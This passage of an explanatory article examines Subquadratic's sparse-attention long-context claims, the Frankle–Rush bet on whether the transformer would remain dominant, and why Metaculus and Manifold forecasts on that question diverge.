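The boldest claims for an efficient architecture in 2026 came from Subquadratic, a startup that launched in May with $29 million in seed funding. Its *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (June 2026) reported near-perfect retrieval from texts of up to 12 million tokens. The method is a form of sparse attention, not a recurrent layer or other fixed-size memory, and the company fitted it to an open-weights model that it doesn't name. The team extended the context in stages from 262K to 2 million tokens and then trained on about a trillion more tokens of books,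 documents and code.

Subquadratic advertises 8 times less attention compute than full attention at 128K tokens, 64.5 times less at 1 million and 128 times less at 2 million. These figures fit a layer that reads the equivalent of about 16,000 tokens for each query, however long the text is. At 12 million tokens that would be 0.13% of the text, the same share the company gives. That share implies a reduction of about 770 times, somewhat below the "nearly 1,000x" in the announcement.

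If compute really grows only in proportion to length, it grows more slowly than in MiniMax's sparse attention, whose index still compares each new token with every earlier one. But Subquadratic says memory use also grows linearly with length, which is no slower than a KV cache.

The quality results are the developer's own:

| Test | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, 13 tasks | 128K | 99.12% |
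| Single needle | 1M and 2M | 100% |
| Single needle | 6M and 12M | 98% |

The announcement reports results on RULER, the harder test, only up to 128K tokens. At that length, a budget of 16,000 tokens covers an eighth of the text, while at 12 million it covers less than a seven-hundredth. RULER includes tasks that require following chains of variables or counting words across the whole prompt, which a small selection of tokens is most likely to fail. Above 128K, the announcement reports only a single-needle search, which even linear models with poor recall can pass. The model card describes the 12-million-token tests as exploratory.

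SubQ's perfect needle score at 1 million tokens shows that its selection can find distant text, whereas Tandon and colleagues' models without full attention missed almost every passkey outside their windows. We don't yet know how well SubQ does when the relevant text is scattered over hundreds of places or doesn't resemble the question. Training the unnamed base model on the same trillion tokens with full attention, at a length where that is feasible, would show how much the change of attention reduces performance.

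Subquadratic reports that Appen, a company that supplies and evaluates AI training data, independently verified its benchmark results. That makes the scores more credible, but it doesn't make the single-needle test any harder. The company's website also advertises a tie for first place on the Decision Index of Artificial Analysis, an outside benchmarking firm. A high rank there would be useful evidence of general ability, but wouldn't show how well the model recalls details across millions of tokens.

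On 2 December 2026 the company released another model, Savant, with a context of 4 million tokens. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*, asked its chief executive, Alex Whedon, why the window was smaller than the 12 million announced in May. Whedon answered that customers needed time to get used to such long contexts. The businesses his company works with usually keep to 100,000–200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. They may do this because of cost, or because they have seen models get worse as the prompt fills up. Most of these customers' work is now at lengths where researchers can still run a full-attention control.

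### Frankle against Rush

In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the training company MosaicML, publicly bet Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, that the transformer would last. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still has the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

In *Podcast episode*, Potts (2022) interviewed Rush about the bet that October. Rush had become interested in S4, a recurrent design by Albert Gu and colleagues that preceded Mamba. He had also given a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that nothing important in their core was different. He took his side of the bet out of optimism about science, hoping that someone in a lab with a small budget could still find something radically new.

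Rush also expected to lose. He argued that training a very large model means planning years ahead, so developers won't risk a major change even if a better architecture exists. Chip designers then build hardware for the architecture that already works, which makes alternatives even harder to try. He called the bet as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

Frankle gave his reasons in *Jonathan Frankle*, an episode of the machine-learning podcast Gradient Dissent. He said that good architectures are simple but rare, and that they last. For example, convolutional networks were still the main architecture in computer vision many years after their invention. He added that in models with more than 10 billion parameters, attention takes little compute compared with the feed-forward layers, so there is little reason to replace it.

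The argument that attention adds little compute was sound for the short contexts of the time, but it is much weaker now that contexts are longer. In the 405B Llama model, attention adds about 1% to the other operations at 2K tokens, but it would far outweigh them at 1 million. Rush's pessimism about cautious developers has also proved partly wrong, since MiniMax put most of its research effort into an unproven design and Moonshot built a 2.8-trillion-parameter hybrid. In these interviews, both men discussed whether the transformer would be replaced or survive. Developers of open-weights models have partly replaced it, layer by layer.

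Frankle was still confident in a later interview, according to TubeGraph, a site that summarises videos. According to its summary, he called it "ahistorical" to expect something to far outperform the transformer, but acknowledged that nobody knows whether transformers are fundamentally better than LSTMs or simply received more of the field's effort. If effort explains much of the transformer's success, its long dominance was weak evidence of its quality, for the same reason that the spread of hybrids is weak evidence of theirs now.

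### Forecasts of 98% and 64%

Forecasters have given quite different odds on nearly the same question. On Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), 19 forecasters put the probability at 98% on 22 November 2025, up from 90% that February. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the probability was 64% on 19 April 2026, up from 56% the previous August. These are the latest available figures, and they predate Kimi K3 and the hybrids without full attention that came out in the summer of 2026.

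The small number of forecasters and the play money may explain part of the gap. The wording could explain all of it. If a hybrid leads the benchmarks, the answer depends on whether a hybrid is "Transformer-like":

$$P(\text{yes})=P(\text{attention-only model leads})+P(\text{hybrid leads})\times P(\text{hybrids count})$$

Suppose everyone agrees that a model with full or sparse attention in every layer has a 30% chance of leading, a hybrid with recurrent layers 68%, and a model with neither kind of attention 2%. Someone sure that hybrids count should then say 98%, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that they count should say 64%, and someone sure that they don't should say 30%. These inputs are invented to reproduce the published odds, but they show that two people can agree completely about the technology and still be 34 points apart.

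A trader on the Manifold page asked about this case, citing Jamba, an early hybrid. The reply was that hybrids count as transformers if the parts added to the transformer wouldn't be breakthroughs on their own. That rule is open to dispute when three quarters of the layers are Gated DeltaNet. According to another trader, Rush said that mixtures of experts count as long as the experts are transformers. When Potts asked whether any model with dot-product attention would lose Rush the bet, Rush replied that they would have to figure it out.

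Another market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, counts a model as a transformer if it passes information between tokens mostly through attention layers, including linear attention. GLM-5.3-Flash easily qualifies under that rule, because KDA is a form of linear attention. If only softmax attention counted, just 11 of its 45 layers would qualify, and the model would not. Mamba-2 has nearly the same mathematical form as gated linear attention, but its designers call it a state space model, so whether a hybrid counts as a transformer could depend on what its makers call its layers.

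The bet is also hard to judge because most of the strongest models are closed. A model's context length doesn't reveal what kind of layers it uses. Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 both accept a million tokens, but K3 uses mostly recurrent layers and M3 uses sparse attention. A chart on Subquadratic's website labels frontier models as using dense attention, but that label comes from a competitor, not from the companies that built the models. When a developer hasn't published a model's layer types, that isn't evidence for either Frankle or Rush.
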